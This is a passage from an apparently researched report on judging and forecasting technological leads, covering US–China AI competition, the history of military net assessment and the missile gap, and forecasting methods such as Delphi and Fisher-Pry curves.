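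Renting restricted American chips was easier for Chinese firms, and in May 2026 the Carnegie Endowment (2026) described it as perfectly legal, even when the data centre was in the United States. Singh's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* cites a forecast by the Institute for Progress that remote access could supply a quarter of China's AI compute by the end of 2026 and a third a year later. Washington moved to restrict this access on 16 November. AsiaOne's *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) reports that overseas data centres supplying large amounts of compute to Chinese firms must get American licences within 90 days. Exporters also need licences to ship advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, unless an American company runs the data centre.

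The record so far therefore shows what happened under leaky controls. Singh also relays a claim by Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and two other Chinese firms built their latest models on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which the United States bars from export to China. If he is right, the quality of those models is weak evidence of what their developers could do with Chinese hardware.

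Supporters of export controls cite chip forecasts. Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, cites an estimate that Huawei will produce only 1 to 2% as much AI computing power as the United States in 2026. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that if American firms exported three million H200s in 2026, China would gain an amount of compute that its own chipmakers could not match before 2028 or 2029. The paper predicts that this would help Chinese developers close the gap with the best American models.

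Sceptics reply that controls have given China a reason to replace American chips altogether. Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a congressional committee in April that the restrictions had slowed Chinese AI in the near term but might speed up Chinese chipmaking later. Domestic firms had 41% of China's AI chip market in 2025, whereas Nvidia alone had at least 90% before 2023. This shift does not by itself show that Chinese chips have improved, because a government that keeps out the best foreign chips raises the domestic share even if local chips get no better.

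The controls may also have changed how Chinese firms work. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) tracks forks, the copies programmers make of other people's code to modify it. Around major American policy announcements, weekly forks of Chinese language-model projects rose by 0.143 per project, compared with 0.012 for American ones. Chinese research also shifted after 2022 towards methods that save compute. The researchers rightly claim only an association, because Chinese open models were improving rapidly over the same period and would have attracted programmers anyway.

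The export controls almost certainly made chips scarcer in China, where smuggled ones can sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. Their effect on how far Chinese models lag is much less certain, because nobody can observe how good those models would have been without the controls. A lag of some months fits either a large effect or a small one.

### Private and state investment

Investment should predict compute and hiring a few years ahead, since data centres take time to build. Private AI investment in 2025 was $285.9 billion in the United States, about 23 times China's $12.4 billion, according to Stanford HAI figures cited in *China has ‘nearly erased’ America’s lead in AI* (Rogelberg, 2026).

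The ratio is smaller for established companies, which pay for much of their AI from their own revenue. Chan compares Microsoft, which spent roughly $80 billion in 2025, with Alibaba, which plans to invest over $53 billion in three years, or about $18 billion a year. Microsoft's annual figure is between four and five times Alibaba's. But the American industry can probably keep spending for longer because it earns more. Epoch AI finds that China's six leading AI firms together earn about 10% as much AI revenue as OpenAI and Anthropic combined.

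Money has predicted who would own the chips better than it has predicted the size of the model gap, which it has predicted poorly. There are four plausible reasons why a 23-fold advantage has produced a lead of only months, and they could all be partly true.

Diminishing returns are the simplest explanation for why much higher American investment has produced only a small lead. If each doubling of compute cuts a model's errors by the same percentage, 23 times the money buys only four to five such cuts. Much American spending also goes on running existing products, and Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* concludes that most AI compute probably doesn't go to the leading developers. But diminishing returns explain the small gap in scores better than they explain China's short lag. American investors were already putting in more than China's present $12.4 billion a year long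 before 2025, so if money were all that mattered, China would be years behind.

The figure for China also leaves out state money. Recorded Future judged that Chinese government funding probably exceeded that of American federal and state governments combined, even though China's central government spent slightly less than the US federal government. Chinese local governments make up the difference. Sinolytics' *China's AI compute centers* counts more than 30 Chinese cities developing such centres, with subsidies encouraging them to build ahead of demand. Beijing has also set up a $138 billion venture capital fund for advanced technology. If it spent all of that on AI over ten years, the ratio would fall from 23 to about 11. Closing the gap entirely would take more than $270 billion a year in uncounted state spending.

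Spillover could account for more. Suppose that a third of each year's progress comes from extra compute and two thirds from better methods, and that the methods reach both countries at once. A follower 20 months behind in compute would then be about seven months behind in capability. That happens to match the measured average, but the one-third share is an illustrative assumption. In reality, some methods stay secret, while distillation lets followers copy some of the gains from compute. Chan doubts that distillation explains most of China's progress, because it can improve a model only so far and Chinese laboratories have published real innovations of their own.

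Finally, most of the effects of America's recent spending may not show up in any test yet. Money raised in 2025 pays for data centres that open in 2026 or 2027, and developers then need months to train models in them.

| If the main reason is | We should expect to see |
|---|---|
| Diminishing returns | Little change in the lag after the new American data centres open, and little advantage for American firms with several times their rivals' compute |
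| Uncounted state money | Chinese developers training models with far more compute than their known funding could buy |
| Spillover | A longer lag once American firms block distillation and keep their best models private |
| Delayed effects | A longer lag from about 2027, even for Chinese firms that never relied on distillation |

Reliable figures for the compute used to develop each Chinese model would help most. If Chinese firms matched a seven-month-old American model with a tenth of its training compute, uncounted spending could hardly explain the result. A longer Chinese lag in 2027 would be harder to interpret, because American firms have recently begun sharing information to stop distillation just as their new data centres are opening. The lag could grow because of reduced spillover or the delayed effect of American investment.

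### Electricity

Electricity limits how many chips a country can run, and China has the advantage. David Fishman, an energy analyst quoted by Rogelberg, says that China's reserve margin, the capacity it holds beyond peak demand, has never fallen below 80%, and that the country adds more electricity demand each year than Germany consumes. Goldman Sachs expects America's ageing grid to hold back AI. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) calls the American lead in data centres fragile for similar reasons, including slow permits.

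Electricity supply has so far been of very little use for predicting who will lead because, as Qian argues, China lacks the chips to use its electricity. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has only 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that the site's power will double by early 2028, from 170 to 351 megawatts, while its computing capacity rises by about three quarters. Abundant electricity does let China use less efficient chips, and electricity supply would become a better predictor if American firms acquired chips faster than they could connect them to the grid.

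### Researchers and where they work

Changes in talent should affect a country's lead more slowly than changes in chips, because researchers take a decade to train and then work for a whole career. The United States still has more AI researchers and developers than any other country. But the number of AI scholars moving there has fallen by 89% since 2017, and by 80% in the past year alone, according to the Stanford figures that Rogelberg reports. More still arrive than leave, so the fall in arrivals could affect the workforce more in the 2030s than it does now.

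China increasingly trains its own AI researchers. Rogelberg also describes a Hoover Institution study of the researchers behind DeepSeek's five main papers, which found that nearly all had studied or trained in China. About a quarter had spent time at American institutions, and most of those then returned to China. Someone forecasting from talent in 2020 would probably have been less surprised by DeepSeek than someone forecasting from chips or money. But talent doesn't explain why American firms have stayed ahead, and head counts don't show whether the best researchers have enough compute to test their ideas.

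### Papers, patents and composite rankings

Forecasters use counts of papers and patents to predict where future products will come from. Chinese work received 20.6% of all citations to AI papers in 2024, and American work 12.6%. China also files more AI patents. But MUFG's *The AI Weekly* (2026), a bank newsletter, notes that American patents attract more citations worldwide and that Chinese applicants file less than 10% of their patents abroad, so most have only had to satisfy Chinese examiners. If these counts were good predictors, China would have led at the frontier by now. One reason they fail is that the leading American companies publish less about their best methods than universities do, so paper counts miss much of the important work.

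Patents can also understate influence. Jin and colleagues found that American patents almost never mention Chinese AI models, although researchers at American companies use those models freely in their papers. This is presumably because company lawyers prefer not to draw attention to a connection with China.

Composite rankings combine many such indicators into one result. The best known is the Critical Technology Tracker of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI), a think tank. For each technology, ASPI collects the papers of the past five years, keeps the most-cited 10%, and calculates each country's share from the authors' institutions. *ASPI's Two-Decade Critical Technology Tracker* (2024) found that China led in 57 of 64 technologies in 2019–2023, up from three in 2003–2007, while the United States fell from 60 to seven. ASPI later extended the list to 74 technologies, and China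 led in 66 of them.

ASPI also rates the risk that one country will monopolise a technology. The risk is high if that country has at least eight of the world's ten leading institutions in the field and at least three times the runner-up's share of highly cited papers. It is medium if the country has at least five of the ten and twice the runner-up's share. In the 2024 edition, ASPI rated 24 of the 64 technologies as high risk, and China led in all 24.

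"Monopoly" here means a concentration of research, not control of supply. The 2023 edition credited China with almost half of the most-cited papers on advanced aircraft engines, yet China's new airliner, the C919, flies on engines from a French-American venture. By 2024 the tracker also ranked China first in research on chip design and manufacturing, while Huawei was still stockpiling foreign memory chips. Engines and chips depend on manufacturing know-how that companies build up over decades and seldom publish. The tracker may still be useful as an early warning, since research can precede production by many years, but nobody has shown how often a lead in papers becomes a lead in products.

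The choice of indicators can reverse the result. The Belfer Center at Harvard's *Critical and Emerging Technologies Index* (2025) included funding, talent and industrial capacity, and placed the United States ahead of China in all five fields it covered. JPMorganChase's *Beyond the Benchmarks* (2026) relies on its analysts' judgement instead of a formula. They see a meaningful American lead overall, but think China is gaining in the areas where gains are hardest to reverse.

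### Whether adoption matters more than invention

All these inputs help to predict who will invent the best AI, but Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, thinks forecasters should watch who spreads it most widely instead. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he argues that economic leadership has passed to the countries that were best at spreading general-purpose technologies, such as electricity, which have uses in almost every industry. Spreading one takes decades and requires many competent engineers and links between universities and ordinary firms, not just a few brilliant laboratories.

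One of Ding's cases is the rise of the United States before the First World War. Germany dominated chemicals, the most glamorous new industry, and had better scientists. Ding argues that America pulled ahead because it spread machine tools and interchangeable parts through dozens of industries, including sewing machines, bicycles and farm equipment. It trained many mechanical engineers and standardised parts such as screws, so methods developed in one industry could easily move to another.

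A rival explanation is that America was rich in resources. The economic historian Gavin Wright found in *The Origins of American Industrial Success, 1879–1940* (1990) that America's manufactured exports relied heavily on natural resources, and increasingly so until the Great Depression. Cheap minerals and a huge home market might have made America rich even if its engineers had been no better than Germany's. With only a few historical cases, these causes are hard to separate. Ding's evidence does make it doubtful that leading in the newest industry is enough. It is less informative about a technology that could speed up invention itself, because none of his cases involved one.

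China's government has made adoption a priority. Its "AI Plus" programme of 2025 called for AI agents and smart devices to reach over 70% of their potential users by 2027 and 90% by 2030. Chan describes Chinese policy as focused more on putting existing models into factories, hospitals and government offices than on building human-level AI. Chinese firms also encourage adoption by publishing their models. *Two Loops* (Luong 2026), a paper for a congressional commission, describes a cycle in which wide use leads to improvements, which attract more users. Programmers had made over 100,000 modified versions of Alibaba's Qwen models by March 2026. By then people had downloaded Chinese open models 1.15 billion times and American ones 723 million times, according to *The ATOM Report*.

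Downloads are an uncertain guide to adoption. Automated systems that fetch the same small model every day inflate the count, while a company that downloads a model once and runs it for a million customers adds only one. Many of the downloads are also outside China, so they don't measure adoption in Chinese factories. Ding himself argued in *The diffusion deficit in scientific and technological power* (2023) that China was considerably better at inventing technologies than at spreading them through its economy. Recorded Future expected adoption to decide which country benefits most from AI, but could not tell which was ahead in adoption. Its analysts found that China led in patents for using AI in many industries, which show what firms hope to do with the technology but not how many are doing it.

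## Judging a lead in military technology

Military technology is harder to compare than AI models, which can be tested on the same questions. Armies have no comparable test short of war, and each hides much of its equipment from the other. Better weapons also help little if troops don't know how to use them.

### Why military leads are hard to measure

*Problems of Estimating Military Power* (Marshall, 1966) points out that a country's military power depends on which opponent it faces and where. Andrew Marshall was then an analyst at the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US Air Force. He complained that most published comparisons only counted divisions, ships and missiles, leaving readers to assume that equal forces meant equal power. In 1940, Germany quickly defeated French and British armies that looked at least as strong on paper.

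A military lead also depends on location. Marshall described maps comparing how many units the United States and China could each keep supplied at different points in Asia. The line where they could supply equal numbers lay far inside the continent, even near India's northern border, although many commentators had assumed otherwise.

He also doubted that countries can be ranked consistently by military power. The rating systems for AI models are built on the assumption that if A is stronger than B, and B is stronger than C, then A is stronger than C, but this may not hold in war. For example, an island state's fleet might blockade a land power, the land power might overrun its neighbour, and the neighbour's submarines might cut off the island's food.

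Governments know more about their own weapons than about a rival's, but even that knowledge is incomplete. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), a report by Congress's auditors, describes how staff cuts in 2025 left the Pentagon's testing office with more work than it could handle and too little expertise to oversee some programmes. Other countries' wars provide some evidence, but it is hard to interpret. In 1982 Israel, flying mostly American aircraft, routed a Syrian air force equipped by the Soviet Union. American officials attributed much of the result to Israeli training and tactics, so the victory was weaker evidence about the aircraft than it first appeared.

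### Net assessment

Marshall responded to these problems with net assessment, which compares two countries' military organisation, doctrine and likely use of their forces as well as their equipment. The American government had tried something similar in the 1950s, when President Eisenhower received yearly studies of how a nuclear war might go. *Evaluating Military Balances Through the Lens of Net Assessment* (Skypek, 2010) quotes Eisenhower's diary on the findings of January 1956. In the war they described, the American economy collapsed for at least six months, and about 65% of the population needed medical care that most of them could not get.

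The Johnson administration ended those studies. Marshall revived the approach at the White House, then directed the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment from October 1973 until 2015. He wanted the office's studies to establish whether the United States had a problem, how big it was, whether it was getting worse, and what was causing it, but he left others to decide what to do about it.

Skypek illustrates the method with two invented countries. Green buys combat aircraft for a decade but can't afford precision bombs for them. When its economy grows, it buys the bombs, and the threat to neighbouring Orange rises sharply even if Green adds no more aircraft. An assessor who had followed the long-term trend might have predicted this. The assessor would also check whether Green's air force had moved from a defensive to an offensive doctrine, and note that Orange was still stronger on land and at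 sea. War games would then help the assessor estimate how the balance might change over the next 20 to 25 years.

Looking for differences of this kind went against military habit. Marshall wrote that when an opponent bought bombers, planners tended to buy more bombers too, rather than better air defences. Matching the enemy saved them from working out how a war would go. He saw the same habit at a 1958 conference on preventing surprise attack, where Western delegates wanted inspectors to watch missiles and bombers and the Soviets wanted them to watch ground forces. The West could have offered to let each side watch what it feared most, but the negotiators considered only identical terms for both.

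Net assessment had critics from the start. Admiral Thomas Moorer, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, thought the idea poorly defined and objected to civilians judging military matters. The armed services were reluctant to hand over unflattering information about themselves, and some of it was out of date. A memo from the Department of Defense (1974) agreed with the message of one naval assessment but called its measures "still rather crude" and easy to discredit.

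Outsiders cannot easily check the office's record because much of its work is secret. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, credits it with foreseeing China's military challenge decades ahead, with about a dozen staff and a research budget of about $20 million. But CNAS was defending the office after Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had ordered its closure, and a list of successes doesn't show much about how often the office was wrong. Hegseth also asked for a plan to rebuild the office to suit his priorities, according to Breaking Defense's *Hegseth orders disestablishing of Office of Net Assessment* (2025). By some accounts it has since reopened with a smaller budget, although the Department of Defense's *Key Officials* (2026) still lists net assessment among former and disestablished positions.

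### The Pentagon's technology tables

During the Cold War, the Pentagon also published a simpler comparison. Each year its head of research gave Congress a table of the 20 basic technologies that mattered most to defence, with a judgement of whether the United States or the Soviet Union was ahead in each. The Christian Science Monitor's *Soviet scientists chip away at US arms lead* printed the ratings for 1984:

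| American position | Technologies |
|---|---|
| Ahead, lead growing | Computers and software |
| Ahead, lead holding | Life sciences; robotics and machine intelligence; signal processing; stealth; submarine detection; telecommunications; automated production |
| Ahead, lead slipping | Electro-optical sensors; guidance and navigation; materials; microelectronics; optics; propulsion; radar |
| Level | Aerodynamics; conventional warheads; lasers; nuclear warheads; power sources |

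The Soviets led in none of the 20. They did better in a second table, which covered weapons that were in service or would be within a year. In the 1985 edition, the Department of Defense (1985) judged the two countries roughly level in the technology of their land forces and their strategic (long-range nuclear) forces. It put the United States ahead in air and naval forces and in communications and intelligence.

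The two tables described different periods. The first covered technologies that engineers could already use and that might change military capability over the next 10 to 20 years, so it was partly a forecast about the weapons of the 1990s. The second showed the results of much older decisions. The department noted that the weapons it was then introducing relied on technologies from the 1960s.

Even the second table left out quantity, training and tactics. In 1984 the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet Union's alliance, built 3,750 tanks to NATO's 1,570, and 4,050 field artillery pieces to NATO's 900. The department therefore considered the Soviets superior on land overall, even though it rated most of the equipment as equal.

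The Christian Science Monitor's *East-West 'battle of the drawing boards'* (1986) gives two reasons why the American lead over the Soviet Union was smaller in weapons than in laboratories. Soviet designers updated their weapons often and in small steps, while American designers waited until they could make large improvements. The Soviets also bought or stole Western technology, which American officials thought could cut two to five years from the development of a weapon.

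Strength in a few technologies was not always enough to build a weapon. The Soviets were about level with the United States in lasers and power sources, two of the things a space-based missile defence would need. But an official argued in a note filed with the CIA's *Two Variants of Unclassified Comparison of Soviet Union and the US* (1986) that they could not compete in building one because they were so far behind in computers and sensors.

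Intelligence analysts also expressed the gap in years. In a 1983 estimate, partly reproduced in CIA's *Declassification Review of NIE 11-12-83, Volumes I and II*, they judged that the technology available for future Soviet weapons was about five years behind the West's. That figure was an average. The Soviets led the world in chemical warfare and some research on directed-energy weapons, such as lasers, but were as much as 15 years behind in some important areas of computing.

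The Pentagon's ratings were judgements, and they sometimes changed faster than the weapons could have. It judged strategic forces roughly level in 1985 but put the United States ahead a year later. A major weapon took eight to twelve years to develop, so most of that change was probably in the assessors' opinions. Critics pointed out that officials had a motive to sound alarmed when Congress was threatening to cut their budget.

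Officials kept reporting that the gap between American and Soviet technology was closing. In 1984 they thought seven American leads were shrinking, but two years later the United States was still ahead in 14 of the 20 technologies and level in the other six. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Red vs. Blue* reports that Robert Everett, chairman of the Defense Science Board, said in 1988 that the gap had narrowed and in some cases disappeared. Yet Air Force Magazine's *A Comparison of Deployed Technology* (1991) shows the United States still ahead in most weapons in service, with the Soviets again gaining in several. The Soviet Union broke up at the end of that year. Some of the narrowing may have been real, but it was a poor guide to who would win.

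A lead in technology also did not settle how a war would go. In 1988 the Pentagon tried for the first time to publish a net assessment of the two alliances' forces in Europe. The Los Angeles Times article *Soviets Closing Arms Technology Gap, U.S. Says* reports that the assessment concluded NATO would probably have to use nuclear weapons within days or weeks of a Soviet attack, because the West was short of ground forces and less ready for a long fight.

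### The missile gap

The best-known error in judging a military lead began in October 1957, when the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. The rocket that carried it, the R-7, could also carry a nuclear warhead to the United States. That December, American intelligence agencies estimated that the Soviets would have up to ten intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) ready sometime between mid-1958 and mid-1959. They expected the total to reach 100 a year after the first ten were ready, and 500 within two or three years.

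The United States had no ICBMs in service at the time. Democrats accused Eisenhower of allowing a "missile gap" to open, and John F. Kennedy made it an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign. The agencies had become less pessimistic by then, but in February 1960 they still expected 140 to 200 Soviet ICBMs by mid-1961.

Eisenhower doubted the missile gap existed. American U-2 spy planes had been flying over the Soviet Union since 1956 and had found very few launch sites. But they had photographed only part of the country, and he could not cite the pictures in public without admitting to the flights. The flights stopped in May 1960, when the Soviets shot one down. In August, an American satellite from the secret Corona programme returned its first film, which covered more Soviet territory than all the U-2 flights combined.

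The official estimate took another year to fall. In June 1961 the agencies' main figure was still 50 to 100 launchers. Air Force intelligence dissented, insisting on at least 120, while the Army and Navy thought there were no more than a few. In September, after satellites had photographed many more of the places where launch sites might be, the agencies cut their estimate to between 10 and 25, which was still too high. The Soviets had four R-7 launch pads at the northern base of Plesetsk and could have fired a few more missiles from their test range in Kazakhstan. The United States was ahead, by then having dozens of ICBMs as well as nuclear missiles on submarines.

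The photo interpreters supplied the evidence for the correction, and Kennedy's own appointees announced it. Robert McNamara, the new defence secretary, studied the photographs in his first weeks and told reporters in February 1961 that he saw no missile gap, which embarrassed the White House. In October, his deputy, Roswell Gilpatric, said publicly that the United States had nuclear superiority.

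The analysts had estimated how many missiles Soviet factories could build and wrongly assumed that the Soviet government would want that many. The R-7 was a poor weapon because crews needed hours to fuel it on a huge, exposed launch pad. Soviet leaders built only a handful and waited for a better design. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, encouraged the mistake by boasting that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages.

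Institutional interests probably affected the estimates too. The Air Force, which wanted more missiles and bombers, gave the highest figures, while the Army and Navy, which competed with it for money, gave the lowest. The low estimate was nearly right, but this does not prove that the Army and Navy had better methods.

### The opposite mistake

A few years later, American officials underestimated the same kind of weapon. In 1965 McNamara said he saw no sign that the Soviets were trying to build a strategic nuclear force as large as America's. By 1970 they had more ICBMs than the United States. The strategist Albert Wohlstetter checked the Pentagon's forecasts from the 1960s in *Is There a Strategic Arms Race?* (1974). The top of the predicted range exceeded the true number in only nine of 51 predictions about Soviet strategic forces.

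Better photographs could not prevent this error, because they showed only what the Soviets had already started to build. Marshall had warned in 1966 that forecasts of a rival's forces became unreliable beyond about four or five years. Within that period, most of a country's spending goes on programmes it has already chosen, but to look further ahead forecasters have to predict decisions that nobody has made yet.

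Statements of doctrine were little help. Soviet military journals published few new ideas in Stalin's last years, yet Stalin started the atomic, missile and air defence programmes that later transformed Soviet forces. After his death the journals were full of debate about strategy, but the forces changed little. Marshall thought that analysts gave too much weight to leaders' supposed beliefs and too little to rivalry between parts of the military. For instance, a Soviet tank marshal who argued for tanks was probably defending his branch's budget.

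### Who gains from a new weapon

Even a correct count of weapons does not show who will benefit from an innovation. The political scientist Michael Horowitz proposed a way to predict this in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010). His adoption-capacity theory bases its predictions on how much an innovation costs and how much an armed force must reorganise to use it well. Like Ding's theory about economies, it gives more weight to adoption than to invention.

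| | Little reorganisation | Major reorganisation |
|---|---|---|
| **Low cost** | The innovation spreads quickly, so early advantages are short | Flexible organisations gain, even poor ones, and set-in-their-ways rivals lose |
| **High cost** | Rich states gain most | Few states adopt it, so the leaders keep their advantage longest |

Aircraft carriers belong in the bottom right of the table. Britain completed the first carrier with a full-length flight deck in 1918, but the Royal Navy still saw carriers mainly as support for battleships. The American and Japanese navies learned to use them as the main striking force, which meant giving pilots much of the status and money that had belonged to gunnery officers. Few other countries have managed this since. Suicide bombing, another of Horowitz's cases, costs little but requires an organisation to recruit and fight very differently. Several newer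 militant groups adopted it, while the Provisional IRA, which had decades of experience with other methods, did not.

The theory is easier to apply to the past than the future. Anyone who knows that Britain lost its lead in carriers can find signs of rigidity in the Royal Navy, but those signs might have been much less obvious in 1920. Horowitz tries to avoid this by using indicators that exist in advance, such as an organisation's age, its spending on experiments, and how narrowly it defines its main task. A country may also have the capacity to adopt a weapon but no use for it. Germany built no working carrier before 1945, probably as much because of its geography and land wars as because of the character of its navy.

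### How hard it is to copy a modern weapon

In *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019), Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli argue that copying military technology has become much harder than it was a century ago. They compare two attempts by a rising power to match the leading one. In 1906 Britain launched HMS *Dreadnought*, whose speed and firepower made earlier battleships obsolete. Germany started building its own the following year, and the ships it produced before 1914 were about as good as the British ones. Much of the knowledge it needed was available outside Britain, and its steel and engineering firms could use it.

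China has had a much harder time matching the American F-22 stealth fighter. Chinese hackers stole large amounts of American aircraft data, and China could buy Russian jets and hire foreign engineers. Still, China's closest equivalent, the J-20, entered service in 2017, about 12 years after the F-22, and early J-20s flew on Russian engines.

The Gillis explain the difference by complexity. A modern fighter combines millions of lines of software with radar, engines and materials that all affect one another, so a small change in one part can cause failures elsewhere. Engineers learn to solve these problems through years of trial and error, and much of what they learn never appears in a blueprint, so someone who steals the design still lacks that knowledge.

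The article drew published replies, including one from Horowitz, and it has at least two weaknesses. First, an exact copy may be the wrong test. China needs to keep American forces away from its coast, and it can threaten their airfields and carriers with missiles instead of building a fighter as good as the F-22. Second, slow imitation can still succeed. China has since put its own engines in the J-20, and by most estimates it now has more J-20s than the 187 F-22s that entered American service. A 12-year lag helps the leader less if the leader stops production, as the United States did with the F-22 in 2011.

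By the same argument, different weapons should probably spread at very different speeds. Building engines and submarines takes decades of accumulated skill, while small drones use parts that anyone can buy, and software can sometimes be copied in full.

### American assessments of China

American officials now rate Chinese weapons by type, much as they once rated Soviet ones, and consider China ahead in some. In March 2024 Jeffrey McCormick, an analyst at the US Air Force's intelligence centre, told Congress that China had the world's leading arsenal of hypersonic missiles, which fly at more than five times the speed of sound and can manoeuvre in flight. The US Army planned to have its first hypersonic missiles ready in 2023 but missed that date.

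It is less clear how much this lead matters. The Congressional Budget Office's *U.S. Hypersonic Weapons and Alternatives* (2023) found that hypersonic missiles could cost about a third more than ballistic missiles with manoeuvrable warheads and would be no more likely to survive, except against very effective long-range defences. A Pentagon-style table would record a Chinese lead in hypersonic missiles, but a net assessor would ask what targets China could destroy only with them.

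The Defense Department reported in December 2024 that China's air force was rapidly modernising its aircraft and drones to match American standards. Chinese firms also make most of the world's small commercial drones and many of the motors and batteries that other countries' drones depend on. In a long war, that manufacturing capacity might matter more than a difference in quality.

The evidence on military AI is thinner. In their *Annual Threat Assessment* of March 2025, the American intelligence agencies judged that China almost certainly had a national strategy to become the world's most influential AI power by 2030, and that its armed forces probably planned to use language models for deception, fake news and cyberattacks. The Defense Department's China report of December 2025 said that Chinese models had narrowed the gap with the leading American ones, and described military interest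 in using AI for drones, intelligence analysis and help with decisions. Most of this evidence concerns plans and research. None of it shows how many Chinese units can use AI in combat, or how well.

China's forces have not fought a major war since 1979, so their performance is especially hard to predict. A comparison of missiles would not reveal problems with command or corruption. The Defense Department has quoted the Chinese military's own complaints about commanders who cannot judge a situation, understand their superiors' intentions or cope with surprises. It also reported that a corruption scandal in 2023, which reached the missile force, might have set back China's plans to modernise by 2027.

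### How long an advantage lasted in Ukraine

The war in Ukraine has directly tested some recent weapons, and several lost their advantage quickly. One was the American Excalibur, an artillery shell guided by satellite navigation. Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute told Congress in 2024 that it hit its target about 70% of the time when Ukraine first used it, but only 6% of the time six weeks later, because Russia had learned to jam the signal. The Washington Post, drawing on Ukrainian assessments, reported a similar drop, but over months.

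Drones have repeatedly gone through the same cycle. Russia and Ukraine both used small radio-controlled drones in huge numbers, and both learned to jam them. In 2024 Russia began using large numbers of drones controlled through a long optical fibre, which need no radio link and so can't be jammed. Ukraine soon had its own. In Horowitz's terms, these weapons are cheap, and an army at war has strong reason to reorganise quickly.

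Some advantages lasted. Ukraine had almost no navy left in 2022, but in 2023 its missiles and sea drones forced Russia to move much of its Black Sea Fleet away from Crimea. Two years later, Russia had not regained control of the western Black Sea. Large warships take years to replace, and Russia could not easily protect those it had left.

Ukraine is also a long war, which gives each side time to respond. If a Chinese attack on Taiwan were decided within weeks, a weapon that worked for six weeks might be enough. The expected length of a war affects how much a short technological lead matters.

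### Why a lead in AI models may not carry over

A better AI model helps an armed force only once the force can use it. Generous, Cook and Pruet, who work at the American nuclear weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, argue in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI* (2025) that the United States has little ability to use its strongest models for many important defence needs. They blame a shortage of suitable computing facilities and slow policy and procurement, and contrast the American situation with the close ties between China's AI companies and its armed forces.

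Their laboratory would gain from the larger programme they recommend. The situation has also changed somewhat since they wrote. In December 2025 the Pentagon gave its staff access to Google's Gemini through a new internal platform, but only for unclassified work. Arranging that is much easier than putting a model on secret networks or into a weapon.

A slow process can cancel out a lead in models:

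lead in fielded AI = lead in models − own delay + rival's delay

If American models are seven months ahead of Chinese ones, but American forces take 24 months to put a new model into service and Chinese forces take 12, then China is five months ahead in fielded AI (24 − 12 − 7 = 5). Nobody has published reliable figures for either delay, so the calculation shows only that a lead of months in models is small compared with the time that military programmes often take. For example, construction of one American Columbia-class submarine began in 2020 and is due to finish in 2031.

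Many military uses don't need the best model. A drone that has lost contact with its operator must recognise a target using the small chip it carries, which can't run a model that needs a data centre. For this, an army needs a small, reliable program, good images of the right targets to train it on, and enough drones. It can lack all of these even if its country's companies lead the world in chatbots.

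Cyber operations are the main exception because they need no new vehicle or ammunition, so a more capable model can be useful almost as soon as an intelligence agency has access to it. In 2026, CAISI and UK AISI also found Chinese models furthest behind in this area. If the American lead in models has given the United States a military advantage so far, that advantage is most likely in hacking.

In *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018), Horowitz compared AI with electricity or the combustion engine, which have many military uses but are not themselves weapons. He argued that if most military AI comes from commercial products, it will spread quickly and early leaders will not keep their advantage for long. If it depends on specialised military systems, he argued, rivals will find it harder to copy. Popular Chinese open-weight models fit the first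 case, since any army can download them. A network that links thousands of sensors and weapons and has been tuned through years of exercises fits the second, because a rival could not get one by copying a model.

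## How long-range technology forecasts are made and how accurate they have been

Forecasting how long a country will stay ahead usually requires predicting when it and its rival will each reach some level of technology. Governments and companies have paid for technology forecasts since at least the 1950s, and a few researchers have checked old ones. They judged from 14% to 89% of the forecasts correct, depending largely on the rules they used to judge them.

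### How forecasters work

One way to forecast a technology is to ask people who work on it, but in a meeting the most senior or talkative person can sway everyone else. Researchers at RAND developed the Delphi procedure in the 1950s to avoid this. An organiser sends a panel of experts the same questionnaire and collects their answers anonymously. The experts then see the middle answer, the spread, and the reasons some gave for unusual answers, and they may revise their own. The organiser repeats this until the answers stop changing much. In one early trial, Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer asked seven experts how many atomic bombs a Soviet planner would need to cut American arms production by a given amount. The first answers ranged from 50 to 5,000 bombs, and the last from 167 to 360.

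That narrowing does not show that the experts moved closer to the truth. Some people probably drift towards the middle because they dislike standing out, and a panel that shares a mistaken assumption will agree on a wrong answer. The National Academies' *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) credits Delphi with improving a generation of forecasts, but supports this claim by citing two of the method's leading advocates.

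Trend extrapolation fits a line or curve to past measurements and extends it, so it needs no panel and anyone can repeat the calculation. *Better Forecasts*, a guide from the forecasting consultancy TFI, warns that the method fails when whatever was driving the trend changes. The forecast also depends on which curve is chosen. The Douglas DC-3 airliner of 1936 cruised at about 200 miles an hour and the Boeing 707 of 1958 at about 600. A straight line through those two points reaches 1,360 miles an hour by 2000, and a curve with constant percentage growth reaches almost 4,900. Nearly all airliners in 2000 flew no faster than the 707, because supersonic flight burns too much fuel and makes too much noise.

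Growth curves allow for a slowdown. The Fisher-Pry model, which TFI also describes, applies when a new technology is replacing an old one. If f is the new technology's share of the market in year t, the model assumes that

ln(f / (1 − f)) = k(t − t₀)

where t₀ is the year in which the share reaches a half and k sets the speed. The left-hand side rises in a straight line, which the forecaster can extend. If a technology had 2% of its market in 2020 and 5% in 2022, the model predicts 90% in 2033. The trouble is that small errors in early data have large effects. If the true share in 2020 was 2.5%, the predicted date moves to 2036. The model also assumes that the new technology will eventually take the whole market, and many never do.

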